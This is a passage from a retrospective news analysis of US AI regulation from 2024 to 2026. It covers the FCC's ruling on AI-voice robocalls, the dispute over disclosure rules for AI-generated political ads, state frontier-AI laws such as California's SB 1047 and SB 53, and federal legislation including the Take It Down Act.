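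The FCC did this without a new statute. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that used an "artificial or prerecorded voice". According to Steptoe's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*, the commission interpreted that phrase to cover current AI technologies that resemble human voices, so callers using them would need the recipient's prior consent. It issued this interpretation as a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what existing law means, which took effect immediately and gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for pursuing offenders.

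The Biden robocall was a weak example of a legal gap. When Fung used it in his February story to show why the country needed new laws, the FCC had just ruled that an old law covered such calls. In September 2024, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million under another existing law, which prohibits callers from faking their numbers to deceive people. Fung's larger point still holds, because telephone law does not cover a fake recording posted online, like the one from Chicago.

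Fung was careful in his report about what the ruling could achieve. Andrew Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, a communications policy group, told him that nobody should expect it to stop "bad actors from doing bad things", but that it would help the FCC deter the companies that carry their calls. The commission can order phone providers off the US network if they persistently help illegal callers. Dan Jasnow, a technology lawyer, also wanted AI-generated content to carry watermarks and phone companies to act faster.

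The robocall numbers in the story support this caution. Americans received about 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, the peak year, and around 55 billion in 2023, a drop of only 6 percent despite a crackdown by state and federal officials. The totals include lawful calls, so they are only a rough measure of how well enforcement works.

### The fight over political ads

The FCC had more trouble with AI in political advertising. On May 22, 2024, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, asked the other commissioners to support a disclosure proposal. Fung's *FCC is considering AI rules for political ads* described it as an early step. The headline's "considering" was accurate, since the FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024) said only that the commission would look into whether to require disclosure. The commissioners still had to vote to open the process,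 collect public comments, and vote again on a final rule.

Under the proposal, an ad containing AI-generated content would need an on-air notice, and the station would keep a written disclosure in its public files. According to Fung's story, which CNN (2024) also published without a byline, the rule would cover broadcast, cable and satellite but not streaming services or social media. A voter might therefore see the same ad with a label on television and without one on a phone. A spokesperson for Rosenworcel told CBS News (*FCC to consider rules for AI-generated political ads on TV, radio*) that the proposal offered the most transparency the commission could enforce under its jurisdiction.

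Fung called the lack of rules on AI in political ads a "yawning gap". Election law already barred campaigns from fraudulently misrepresenting other candidates or parties, but it was unclear whether the ban covered AI-generated content. In 2023, Republicans on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, blocked an attempt to settle the question.

The two agencies then disputed who had authority. No report by Fung on this dispute is known. In a June 3 letter, the FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, told Rosenworcel that parts of her plan fell within his agency's "exclusive jurisdiction" and would "sow chaos" among campaigns (Cooksey, 2024). His Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, disagreed, writing that no single agency had the jurisdiction or capacity to deal with the whole issue, according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*.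 The FCC claimed authority under the Communications Act of 1934 and the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act and advanced the proposal in July.

Cooksey did not want his own agency to write new rules either. Axios (2024) reported in August that he was proposing to regulate AI in election ads only through the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. Weintraub replied that the FEC's authority was "limited, but it's not nonexistent". In September the FEC confirmed that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. This answered the question in Fung's story but did not require any labels.

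Opponents of the FCC plan had a serious argument that the agency lacked the authority to carry it out. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, compared the plan to the Federal Reserve regulating political ads because campaigns buy them with money, according to Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024). Brendan Carr, a Republican FCC commissioner, said the decision belonged to Congress. He cited *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court's June 2024 ruling that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. West had warned Fung about this kind of challenge four months before the ruling. The FCC adopted no final rule before the election.

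Fung's February story warned that deepfakes could overwhelm elections "at an unprecedented scale". The evidence from 2024 does not support that fear. In December, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in that conclusion, and its figure excludes private messages and phone calls, but such a small share is hard to reconcile with the warning.

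### The states

Fung mentioned state legislatures only in the last clause of his February story, but they moved faster than Congress. Colorado enacted a law in May 2024 on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm.

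Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, after technology companies said it could drive AI businesses out of the state. CNN's website carried a report on the veto from Reuters (2024), and no known story on the bill carries Fung's byline. But Newsom also asked experts to help California develop "workable guardrails" and ordered state agencies to expand their assessment of catastrophic risks from AI.

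### The forecast after 2024

Fung correctly predicted that Congress would probably not pass a meaningful AI law in 2024. Schumer's group published its promised framework that May, a roadmap that recommended $32 billion a year for nonmilitary AI research but left committees to draft the bills. By the end of the year, Congress had passed none of the election deepfake bills.

Fung had left CNN by then and did not cover what followed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order on voluntary government review of AI models.

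Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act. In May 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers that the agency was preparing for the act, which he said would "significantly expand" its power to protect people from graphic deepfakes and non-consensual images (Ferguson, 2025). Trump signed it days later. The unnamed industry official in Fung's story had expected a law of about this scope, though the act does not cover election deepfakes.

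West's warning about the states proved the most accurate. In 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. California then enacted SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

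Gallant had predicted in the story that regulating AI would probably take "a dramatic and potentially catastrophic, catalyzing event". California passed its law without one, but the prediction remains open for Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 2026, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.
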